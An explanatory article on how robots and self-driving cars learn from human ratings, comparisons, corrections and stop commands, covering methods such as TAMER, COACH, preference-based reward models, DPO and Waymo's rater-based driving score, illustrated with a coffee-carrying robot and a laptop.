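# Training robots and autonomous vehicles on human preferences and ethical feedback

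## How a robot is trained and where people give feedback

Many robots and self-driving cars now learn their behaviour from data instead of following control rules that engineers wrote by hand. Some of that data comes from people's reactions. Someone who uses, supervises or merely meets a robot may rate what it did, push its arm, stop it, take over the controls or object that it behaved wrongly. Engineers can turn each reaction into a signal that changes the robot's later behaviour. The wider field is called embodied AI. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it in *Embodied AI* as AI that interacts with the physical world, as opposed to AI that only solves abstract problems in the digital world.

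Suppose the owner of a home robot sits at a desk and asks for coffee. The shortest path from the kitchen counter to the owner's hand passes over an open laptop. The robot carries the hot cup along that path because it is quicker and nobody gave it any instructions about laptops. Robotics laboratories have used this scene for years. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot arm carry a cup over a laptop while participants pushed the arm away from the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) and Ngui, McBeth and Amato's *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also use cups and laptops.

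### The policy and how it learns

A policy is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. The coffee robot's policy takes in camera images, joint positions and the owner's request, and outputs movements. A trajectory is a step-by-step recording of everything the robot sensed and did, for example during one coffee run. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that learned policies have largely replaced analytical controllers in state-of-the-art robotics, and it sorts learned policies into specialists and generalists.

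The generalists are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot movements (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). Google introduced the term in 2023 with its RT-2 model. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Web pretraining gives a VLA general knowledge about laptops and coffee, but the model does not automatically use that knowledge when it moves the arm. In LIBERO-Plus, a test suite that Kadam and Parsa review, many models largely ignored their instructions.

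Imitation learning trains a policy to copy actions that people demonstrated, usually by controlling the robot themselves. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) formalizes this as raising the log probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated movements, averaged over the dataset. The policy learns what the demonstrators did, but not why. If they all worked at desks with no laptop in the way, nothing in the data would lead the policy to go around one. Demonstrations also take skilled people a lot of time. Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that a task usually requires hundreds of them, though Kadam and Parsa list several systems that adapted to a new task with about fifty.

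Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. It needs a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and it searches for a policy that makes the expected total score as high as possible:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Suppose the designers of the coffee robot subtract one point for every second of travel. If the path over the laptop takes six seconds and the path around it takes eight, the scores (leaving out the discount) are −6 and −8, and training favours the path over the laptop even though nothing has malfunctioned. If the designers also subtract five points for passing over electronics, the scores become −11 and −8, and training favours the detour.

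Nobody can write such penalties by hand for every object in every home, so researchers try to learn them from people. A reward model is a reward function learned from human feedback. Merker and colleagues use a simple kind, a weighted sum of features such as the cup's distance from the laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright it stays. The system learns what the owner wants by estimating the weights. Other systems use a neural network instead of a weighted sum. Merker and colleagues start from the problem that people can only attend to so much while they teach. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup level may provide no usable evidence about the laptop.

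### Once round the loop

Bıyık divides a robot's training into pretraining at the factory, fine-tuning after delivery, and continual learning from then on. The last two stages can run as a loop of deploying, recording, labeling, retraining, testing, and redeploying.

People's part in training is most visible while the robot is working. The owner sees the cup swing towards the laptop and pushes the arm, says "go round", hits the stop button or takes the controls. The robot records the run, including the owner's reaction. Later someone, perhaps the owner or a reviewer at the manufacturer, labels the recording by marking whether the coffee arrived, which of two runs was better, or whether the robot did something wrong. Engineers then decide which recordings to train on, often combining those from a whole fleet.

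Testing comes next, and it is easy to do badly. Kadam and Parsa describe a check called LIBERO-PRO, in which two well-known VLAs that scored above 90% on the standard version of a simulated benchmark dropped to 0% when testers moved objects slightly from their training positions. A coffee robot that avoids the laptop in one test kitchen may have learned little more than where that laptop was. People also judge the robot's performance at this stage. In the RoboArena project, evaluators at seven institutions watched pairs of policies without knowing which was which, and made more than 600 comparisons. Finally, somebody has to approve the release.

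Most research on this loop has been done in laboratories. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened 199 records and kept 20 studies in which real participants trained a robot and researchers measured the effects on both the robot and the participants. In several studies, researchers pretrained the robot in simulation before asking anyone for feedback. Pilot studies with fewer than 25 people outnumbered larger studies, and even in the larger ones the participants were not representative of the robots' eventual users.

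A robot can respond to some feedback without being retrained. Retraining changes the policy's weights, so the effect lasts and reaches every robot that receives the update. Adapting within a session leaves those weights unchanged. Hi Robot, a system in Kadam and Parsa's survey, takes spoken corrections during a task. A high-level model turns each correction into a new subtask in words, and a separate controller carries it out. Losey and colleagues' robot had no large network to retrain. It kept a running estimate of how much the person cared about, for instance, the laptop, revised it with each push and replanned the rest of a 15-second motion. A conventional arm gives way while someone pushes it and then returns to its original path.

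This kind of adaptation can be lost quickly, because most VLAs take in only the current camera images, the current instruction and the robot's current position. A remark from two minutes ago has no effect unless another part of the system stores it, so the robot may well carry coffee over the laptop again tomorrow.

### What a reaction can express

The owner grabs the arm and pulls it round the laptop. They may be expressing a preference, because they don't like drinks passing over their desk. A different owner might not mind, and the same owner might accept the risk when in a hurry. The owner could also be giving an instruction to go round this time. People sometimes ask for things they don't personally care about, perhaps because a visitor looks nervous, and they can withdraw the request a minute later. Or the owner could be making an ethical judgement that it is wrong to risk this laptop,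 regardless of what they like or ask for.

Preference, instruction and ethical judgement are easy to confuse in the scene so far because all three recommend the same detour. They differ if the laptop belongs to a guest who has left the room, and the owner, who is late and likes the quick route, says "straight over, please". The owner's preference and instruction then both favour the path over the laptop, but the ethical judgement still opposes it. A reward model fitted to the owner's choices would rank the quick path first. It would accurately model the owner, but following it could still damage the guest's laptop.

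Losey and colleagues distinguish two reasons for pushing a robot: it may be doing the task incorrectly, such as tilting a cup until it spills, or it may be doing it in a way the person dislikes, such as carrying the cup too high. The standard mathematics treats both as weights in one objective. Merker, Walker and Bobu, in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), gave participants four aims for a coffee-carrying robot: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics and stay away from people. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one aim can outweigh a loss on any other. That seems a fair way to treat someone's taste in mug height, but much less obviously a fair way to treat the safety of the person sitting next to the mug.

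Silence is harder still to read. Nobody told the coffee robot to avoid the laptop, but nobody gave permission to cross it either.

### What a body changes

Developers of chatbots also train on human feedback, and many of their methods work for robots. But while a chatbot can produce two answers to compare in moments, a robot has to carry out each attempt, and someone has to reset the objects it moved. Recorded video avoids repeated resetting, but people still have to watch the clips. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, covering every pair of options required up to 153 comparisons for a single context. If each comparison involved two 15-second clips, that would mean well over an hour of viewing. Participants in the same study needed about four minutes to complete a questionnaire and a little over six to say or type what they thought in their own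 words.

Some errors also cannot be undone, which limits the behaviour researchers can ask people to judge. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated motions because running arbitrary ones on a real arm is unsafe without a filter. But a filter removes the bad behaviour that people would have rejected, and they cite research in which reward models calibrated on such filtered data scored rejected behaviour too highly. Ngui and colleagues collect feedback in extended reality for a similar reason, since a person can place a virtual arm in a damaging position without breaking anything. Simulation seems sensible for risky motions, though people may judge a simulated spill more calmly than a real one.

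The owner also has only a few seconds to object between noticing where the cup is going and seeing it pass over the laptop. Large VLAs leave even less time because they run only a few times per second and typically output an action chunk, a short series of movements that the robot carries out before the model runs again. A spoken objection that arrives in the middle of a chunk may have no effect until the next one.

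Timing also affects the quality of feedback. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot made deliveries, and asked them whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group could vote thumbs up or down at any time, while the other was prompted after every third crate. The prompted group voted more often (9.2 times on average against 5.2) and more favourably (93% thumbs up against 78%), but the unprompted votes were a much better guide to how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts always came as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval, so the experiment does not show how well a better-timed prompt would work. It suggests, though, that asking on a fixed schedule can miss important moments.

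Finally, a robot moves through space that other people use. A bystander is someone the robot affects who neither owns nor instructs it, like the guest with the laptop or a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. A chatbot's answer can also harm third parties, but usually someone has to read it and act on it first. A robot arm or a car can harm them directly. Training doesn't collect bystanders' reactions unless a designer arranges for it.

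### The kinds of feedback

The table sets out the main kinds of feedback, with the coffee run as the example.

| Kind | Example | Cost to the person | What it tells the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "Two out of five" | Watching one run and choosing a score | Roughly how good the run was, but not which part was at fault |
| Comparison | "The detour was better" | Watching two runs and choosing one | Which run is better, but not why |
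| Correction | A push away from the laptop, or "further left" | Attention during the run and some effort | A better path close to the one the robot was taking |
| Stop | Pressing the stop button | Constant attention, and an unfinished task | That something was, or was about to become, unacceptable |
| Takeover | Steering the cup to the desk by hand control | Attention, effort and skill | When the person stepped in, and what they did instead |
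| Success label | "Coffee delivered" | One click afterwards | Whether the run reached its goal, but nothing about the risks on the way |
| Ethical judgement | "It's wrong to risk her laptop" | Thought, and knowledge of who is affected | That the behaviour was wrong or permissible, but not which path to take |

The kinds of feedback that are easiest to give tend to carry little information per answer. Bıyık notes that comparisons and ratings spare people the work of demonstrating but may require many more rounds of interaction. The saving in effort may also be mainly physical. Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered comparison questions with 12 others who guided the robot arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding, a difference too small to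 be statistically significant in groups of that size. Bıyık also reports that learning from spoken or written remarks was almost twice as fast in real time as learning from comparisons, because people had to watch only one run.

A correction is a different kind of feedback from a demonstration. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for the best behaviour, independent of anything the robot has just done. A correction improves a particular imperfect trajectory. For this reason, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats corrections as relative evidence that the corrected motion is better than the original, though not necessarily the best available.

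When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, they also move it relative to the table edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. Ngui and colleagues point out that the robot could take any of these changes as the reason for the correction. They propose that the person move the laptop instead, while the robot repeats the same motion. Only the laptop has changed, so only the laptop can explain why the motion is now acceptable. In their tests, a cup stood beside the laptop, and no model could learn from pushes alone that the laptop was the thing to avoid, but one of their models could when the laptop was moved. The researchers generated these examples themselves, so the tests don't show whether an owner would think to move the laptop as a robot approached with hot coffee.

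## Ratings and comparisons of robot behaviour

A person can rate a robot's run, or say which of two runs was better, without knowing how to do the task. Each answer carries little information, so much of the research on such feedback is about reducing the number of answers needed.

### Live ratings

In the simplest arrangement, a trainer watches the robot and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used such signals in a training method called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A TAMER agent learns a function H(s, a) that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in situation s. At every step, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. If the trainer reacts, the agent compares the reaction with its prediction and moves the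 prediction part of the way towards it. If the trainer does nothing, the prediction doesn't change, because the trainer may have looked away or already be satisfied.

TAMER treats the trainer's feedback as a judgement of what the agent has just done, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer has already thought ahead. An owner who presses "bad" as the cup swings left has worked out that it is heading for the laptop. When a robot acts several times per second, nobody can react to one action before the next begins, so TAMER spreads each press over the last few steps according to how long people usually take to respond. In Tetris, one of the two test tasks, people practised for about ten minutes and then trained the agent for about fifteen. TAMER agents learned a good policy in fewer attempts than agents that learned from a programmed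 reward.

Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, though they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues did test it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), and found that people's approval of an action depends on how the learner currently behaves. Their method, COACH, therefore reads approval as an estimate of the action's advantage:

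A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected total reward after the robot takes action a in situation s, and V is the expected total if it behaves as it usually does. A positive advantage means the action is better than the robot's usual behaviour.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner, in effect, subtracts 0.5 points for every second of travel and 4 points for passing over the laptop. Route A takes 10 seconds and crosses the laptop, so it scores −5 − 4 = −9. Route B takes 14 seconds and goes around the laptop, so it scores −7. If the robot takes each route half the time, its average score is −8 and route B has an advantage of +1 over that average. Once the robot takes route B nine times out of ten, its average score is −7.2 and route B's advantage shrinks to +0.2, so the owner hardly praises the detour any more.

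A TAMER agent would predict less praise for route B as the trainer's praise faded, even though the route is as good as ever. A clumsy early attempt that earned warm praise might then outrank it. COACH uses each signal to adjust the policy directly, making the action more likely in proportion to the approval. When the praise fades, the adjustments get smaller, but the robot keeps taking route B. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach several behaviours to a physical robot.

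TAMER and COACH both depend on someone watching while the robot practises. That is manageable for fifteen minutes of Tetris, but many tasks need thousands of hours of practice.

### From comparisons to a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on a small sample of human judgements and used it to score the rest of the behaviour. They asked people for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. Each person watched two clips, each lasting one to two seconds, then marked one as better, marked them as equally good, or declined to compare them.

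To learn from such choices, the system needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two trajectories, and the predicted preference depends only on the difference between them. In the coffee scene R_A is −9 and R_B is −7, so under the model the owner prefers route B with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. About one time in eight, the owner would pick route A, the laptop route, perhaps through haste or inattention. If the two totals were equal, the probability would be 0.5.

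In practice the robot sees the choices and has to work out the rewards. Training does this by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model predicts people's answers:

loss = −Σ log P(the trajectory that the person chose)

The sum includes every recorded comparison. Suppose the reward model starts with the correct penalty for time but no penalty for laptops. It scores route A at −5 and route B at −7, which gives a 12% chance that the owner prefers B. When the owner does prefer B, that comparison adds 2.13 to the loss. With the correct laptop penalty, it would add only 0.13. Training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and changes them more when the model had assigned the owner's choice a lower probability.

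A single comparison can easily train the wrong preference into a model. Suppose the owner prefers route B, which takes four seconds longer than route A but crosses the laptop one fewer time. If the reward is a weighted sum of seconds and crossings, the first training step changes the weight on time four times as much as the weight on laptops. The model mostly learns that the owner doesn't mind waiting. Further comparisons, such as one between two routes that take equally long, have to correct this.

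Christiano and colleagues added some protections against overconfidence. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted 0.88 to 0.84 and caps predictions at 0.95. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs.

### Training on the learned reward

Reinforcement learning can proceed as usual once there is a reward model to score each step. Meanwhile, people compare clips of the policy's latest behaviour, and the reward model trains on their answers. These comparisons have to continue throughout training because a better policy reaches situations that the early clips didn't show. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, one policy learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

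The main robotics test in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used eight simulated tasks, such as making a legged body run. Robots trained on rewards learned from 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as those trained on the tasks' real reward functions. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 took about an hour. Depending on the task, human answers were 50% to 100% as efficient as perfectly consistent answers generated by computer, except on one task where they did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

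The researchers also trained behaviours for which nobody had written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. People can easily recognize a good backflip, even though it is hard to write a formula for one. These results were early evidence that comparisons could train large neural networks, but they came entirely from simulation. Each task was run only once with human feedback, and the researchers supplied the judgements for the backflip.

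### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023. Their starting point was that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for straying too far from a reference policy, often the one that imitation learning produced. With that penalty, the best possible policy has a known form:

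π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy produces trajectory y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference policy, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the two together. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward of a trajectory as β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every trajectory from the same starting situation. The constant cancels when two such trajectories are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a preferred trajectory w and a rejected one l:

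loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Lowering the loss makes the preferred trajectory more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference policy.

Suppose the coffee robot learned from demonstrations to take route A 80% of the time and route B 20%, and that B's reward is 2 points higher. If β is 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of B by e², or about 7.4, which raises its share to 65%. If β is 0.5, it multiplies them by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the share to 93%. So even a robot that has learned its owner's preference perfectly may still cross the laptop fairly often if the designers keep it close to the demonstrations.

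DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, which removes a training stage and a possible source of error. But a reward model can score new trajectories that nobody has compared, while basic DPO learns only from the recorded pairs. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the choice of pairs as the central design decision. If the two trajectories in a pair don't differ in a way that matters, such as comfort or safety, the policy may improve very little.

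Several driving systems build preference pairs in different ways. DriveDPO combines similarity to human driving with a rule-based safety score, so it can reject a trajectory that looks human but is unsafe. VL-DPO has a vision-language model choose between trajectories to reduce the need for human annotators. TakeAD builds pairs from takeovers. Some of this data is only loosely "preference" data, because a formula or another model may have supplied the judgement.

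### Choosing what to ask

When people do answer the questions, a robot can save their time by choosing its questions well. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their robot kept a range of possible reward weights in play and picked the pair of trajectories whose answer should rule out as many of them as possible, a rule called volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues later chose questions by information gain:

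information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the person's answer, and the second is high when the answer would be unpredictable even if the robot knew exactly what the person wanted. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

The coffee robot might have two explanations for its owner's choice of route B and consider them equally likely. The correct one is that the owner takes off 0.5 points per second and 4 for the laptop. The other is that the owner finds slow movement soothing and doesn't care about laptops, so each second adds 0.5 points. Route B is exactly 2 points ahead under both explanations, so asking about A and B again wouldn't help the robot work out which is right.

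The robot could instead clear the laptop away and offer a 10-second route and a 14-second route. The short route now has an 88% chance of being chosen under the first explanation and a 12% chance under the second. The expected gain is a little under half a bit, so a few such questions should be enough to show which explanation is right. If the robot showed two identical clips, it also couldn't predict the answer, but it would gain nothing because the answer would be a coin toss under either explanation. When answers are modelled with Bradley-Terry, volume removal scores the identical clips as highly as the useful question, since either answer appears to rule out half the possibilities.

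Bıyık reports that choosing questions by information gain required about a tenth as much data as earlier methods such as volume removal. The method also included a rule for when to stop asking questions, and it let people answer "about the same". Finding the best question takes computing time, so the group developed a way to choose a varied batch of questions at once. In other versions, people say how much better one option is, or whether they would like more or less of some attribute, such as speed.

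Christiano and colleagues asked people about the clips on which their reward models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. They called this disagreement a crude approximation of uncertainty.

### A general reward model for robots

The methods described so far learn a separate reward model for each task or person. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model for many tasks and robots. Given a video of a robot and its instruction, the model estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame and whether it has succeeded.

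Earlier general reward models learned mainly from successful demonstrations, where progress is easy to label because the halfway point of the video counts as 50% done. Failed attempts are harder to label. When a robot lifts a cup, drops it and tries again, there is no obvious percentage for each moment, so developers left much of this footage unused. Liang and colleagues use it in comparisons, which don't require percentages. They pair a successful run with a failed run of the same task and label the success as better. They also pair a run that matches the instruction with a run of a different task, and a normal video with a copy in which part of the action plays backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. A program creates all these comparisons from existing data, without extra human labelling.

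The training data contains more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The model is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that learns to predict progress, success and which of two trajectories is better. Training uses the same number of frames from each video so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

Liang and colleagues then collected 976 new trajectories at three institutions and checked whether Robometer's final scores put failed, mediocre and successful runs in the right order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed one. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed runs raised it to 0.54, and including the failures raised it to 0.64. If no scores are tied, 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order. The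 best competing model, RoboReward, reached 0.50. All three versions of Robometer were about equally good at showing steady progress through successful runs, so the comparisons mainly helped it detect bad ones.

Robometer also used its scores as rewards to train real robots. A pretrained vision-language-action model that succeeded at a task 20% of the time reached 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, compared with 55% for RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so these are 17 and 11 successes. RoboReward had often given full marks for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. People only had to put the objects back between attempts.

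Robometer judges whether a robot did the task, not whether it did it in a way people like. Both coffee routes end with the cup at the desk, and none of Robometer's three kinds of comparison would favour the detour over another successful run. Liang and colleagues note that the model has no direct information about contact forces and that they did not train it to predict dangerous states. They suggest adding a separate safety output.

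### Rated driving

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published a large collection of human ratings for self-driving research. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, chosen because they are rare, including flocks of birds, debris, people directing traffic and cyclists losing control. In one sample of about 6.4 million miles of driving, an automated search picked out 0.1% as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the total. Waymo's benchmark web page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003%, which doesn't match those figures.

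In each scene, a rater finds the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A separate model generates up to 64 possible five-second trajectories, and software narrows them to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three to score, at least one of which has to show good driving. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

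The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) uses these ratings to judge a new trajectory that no rater has seen. It checks the planned position of the car after three seconds and after five. If the position is close enough to a rated trajectory, the plan receives that trajectory's rating. Otherwise the score falls quickly with distance:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance from the rated trajectory divided by the distance allowed. When the car is travelling at 11 metres per second or more, the allowance after five seconds is 1.8 metres to the side and 7.2 metres forwards or backwards, and d is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise ratios. A plan that is 2.16 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10 after five seconds therefore has d = 1.2 and scores 6.3 at that time. At low speeds the allowances are half as large. The final score averages the scores at the two times and cannot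 fall below 4.

The older measure, average distance error, is the average gap between the planned path and a single reference path, usually the one the car actually took. It penalizes a car for passing an obstacle on the left if the recorded car passed on the right, even when both were safe. Xu and colleagues plotted the two measures for 19 systems and found only a mild relationship. More recently, *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten systems. The one with the largest distance error, about 3.6 metres over five seconds, had a higher RFS than three that stayed closer to the recorded path.

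The supplement to *WOD-E2E* describes a more direct test. The researchers made a simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it, and recorded collisions, progress and departures from the road. The human-based score ranked the same trajectory best as the simulation did 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance error. This is good evidence for the ratings but weaker evidence for the formula that extends them to new plans, because raters had already scored the trajectories the simulated car followed.

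Developers now use the score for training as well as testing. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on just 479 rated moments to improve a driving model trained by imitation. For each moment, the model proposed eight trajectories, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average, which is close to COACH's idea of "better than usual". The model's score on the hidden test scenes rose from 7.91 to 7.99, the best result in Waymo's 2025 competition.

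Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open and scores have risen slightly. Sun and colleagues report 8.110. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, report 8.135, which they reached by adjusting how strongly a driving model's written reasoning influences its plan. Rowe and colleagues found that the driving recorded in the dataset scores only 8.13 on the validation scenes. The hidden test uses different scenes, so these results don't establish that the models have matched the recorded drivers. They suggest that competent driving can score well below 10 on this scale, and that gains of a few hundredths are weak evidence of safety on the road. The standard test also never uses the planned trajectory to control a car.

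### What a ranking leaves out

The owner who preferred route B gave no reason. The robot can ask more questions, but it can only distinguish between explanations that its designers included. If the owner actually objected to the cup passing a cat asleep beside the laptop, and the reward model has no feature for cats, no number of comparisons will reveal this. A neural network that learns from video might learn to respond to the cat, or to something else that happened to be in the same clips.

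A ranking also doesn't show whether the better option is good enough. Raising or lowering both routes' scores by 100 points leaves the Bradley-Terry probability at 0.88. An answer of "about the same" can mean that both runs were excellent or that both spilled the coffee. If every available route passes over somebody's laptop, the robot still learns to prefer one of them, even though the owner might have wanted it to stay in the kitchen and ask.

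Ratings on a fixed scale can help because a rater can give every option a failing score. But the scale must distinguish serious faults from minor ones. Under Waymo's basic deductions, a trajectory with one safety fault scores 8, the same as a trajectory that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. The floor of 4 on a plan's score hides further differences, since a plan that closely matches a trajectory rated 1 gets the same score as a plan far from anything the raters considered. People's errors and biases add to these problems.

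Finally, a comparison records only the view of the person who made it. If the laptop belongs to a guest, the data don't show that a second person had something to lose. Waymo's raters are told to consider the safety of other road users, which is an advantage over asking only the passenger. But they still judge from a recording, and a cyclist who felt that the car came too close cannot add a score.

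## Pushes, spoken corrections and stop commands as evidence of what people want

When an owner pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the push is evidence of what the owner wants, because the owner could have left the arm alone. This is true even though the owner isn't answering a question, as someone comparing two clips is. Much robotics research starts from this observation and assumes that the person has a reward function in mind, that the robot doesn't know it, and that whatever the person does is evidence about it.

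### One formula for many kinds of act

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treated each act as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody had laid the options out. To interpret an act, a robot's designers first list what else the person could have done. Then they decide which robot behaviour each option stands for, because a reward function scores behaviour and can't score a shove or a sentence. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

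P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum covers every option. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they make fewer mistakes. Researchers call such a person noisily rational. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

Someone who presses the stop button chooses to have the arm freeze where it is rather than finish its motion. The owner who subtracts 0.5 points per second and 4 for crossing the laptop scores the 10-second laptop route at −9. If this owner scores a frozen arm and no coffee at −7, they press stop with probability 0.88. An owner who doesn't mind the arm crossing the laptop scores the same route at −5 and presses stop with probability 0.12. A robot that considered both owners equally likely would therefore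 be 88% confident after a stop that it was dealing with the first, which gives it a reason to plan a different motion next time.

The table gives some of the acts that Jeon and colleagues fitted into the formula.

| What the person does | What else they could have done | Behaviour the act stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two clips | Prefer the other | The chosen clip |
| Pushes the arm | Push it differently | The robot's path, bent to fit the push |
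| Presses stop | Nothing | The path so far, then standing still |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Give another instruction | Any path that stays off the rug |
| Scolds the robot | Praise it | What the person had expected instead |
| Leaves a carpet spotless | Walk on it | Past behaviour that would leave it spotless |

The second column matters most for language. A robot could obey "don't go over the laptop" by never leaving the kitchen. But an owner who wanted that would have said "stay there", so a robot that considers what the owner could have said instead will look for a route around the laptop.

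A robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, as long as each act depends only on the reward function and not on the other acts. Jeon and colleagues also let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations helped most at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons helped more later. The researchers point out that a person's choice of feedback is also informative, since an owner who hits the stop button has decided that a gentle nudge wouldn't be enough.

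The weakness of this approach is that designers have to guess which options a person has. If an owner is across the room and can't reach the robot's arm, a robot that assumes they could have pushed it will misread their failure to do so. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### Treating a written reward function as evidence

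Even a hand-written reward function can go into the formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. Designers try out a reward function in the situations they have thought of and keep it if the robot behaves well there. It is therefore good evidence about what they want in those situations and poor evidence about anything else:

P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(β · true reward of the behaviour that the written function produces in testing)

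Suppose the coffee robot's designers wrote the reward function "minus half a point per second" and tested it in a kitchen without laptops. Every run in that kitchen would score the same whether or not the true reward function included a 4-point penalty for crossing a laptop. The written function therefore fits both possibilities equally well, and the robot should remain as unsure about laptops as it was before. If it considers the penalty 50% likely, it would expect to lose 2 points by crossing a laptop, the same as by taking a four-second detour, so it has good reason to be careful or to ask.

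### Learning from a push

A push displaces the arm at one moment, but the reward function scores whole trajectories. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, whose 2017 method Jeon and colleagues fit into their scheme, had the robot work out the trajectory that the push implied:

corrected path = original path + A⁻¹ · push

The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the displacement smoothly over the moments before and after the push, while the start and end of the path stay where they were. The robot then compares the features of the two paths. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the simplest update is

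new weights = old weights + α · (features of corrected path − features of original path)

where α sets how much the robot learns from one push. If the owner's push takes the cup 30 centimetres further from the laptop and also happens to lower it by 10 centimetres, the weight on laptop distance rises and the weight on height falls. On the next run the robot gives the laptop more room and carries the coffee lower, though the owner may never have thought about height.

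Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning and list reducing it as one of their main contributions. In 2018 the same group published one remedy, in which the robot picks the single feature the person most probably meant to change and updates only that feature's weight, so someone who wants to change two features has to push twice.

Bayes' rule does the same job while keeping track of how sure the robot is. Take the owner who minds about the laptop, and add one point for the effort of pushing. Letting the robot cross scores −9, while pushing it onto the 14-second detour scores −7 − 1 = −8. With β = 1, a difference of one point gives a 0.73 probability of a push. For an owner who doesn't mind, the scores are −5 and −8, and the probability of a push is about 0.05. If the robot starts with even odds and the owner pushes, then

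P(minds | push) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

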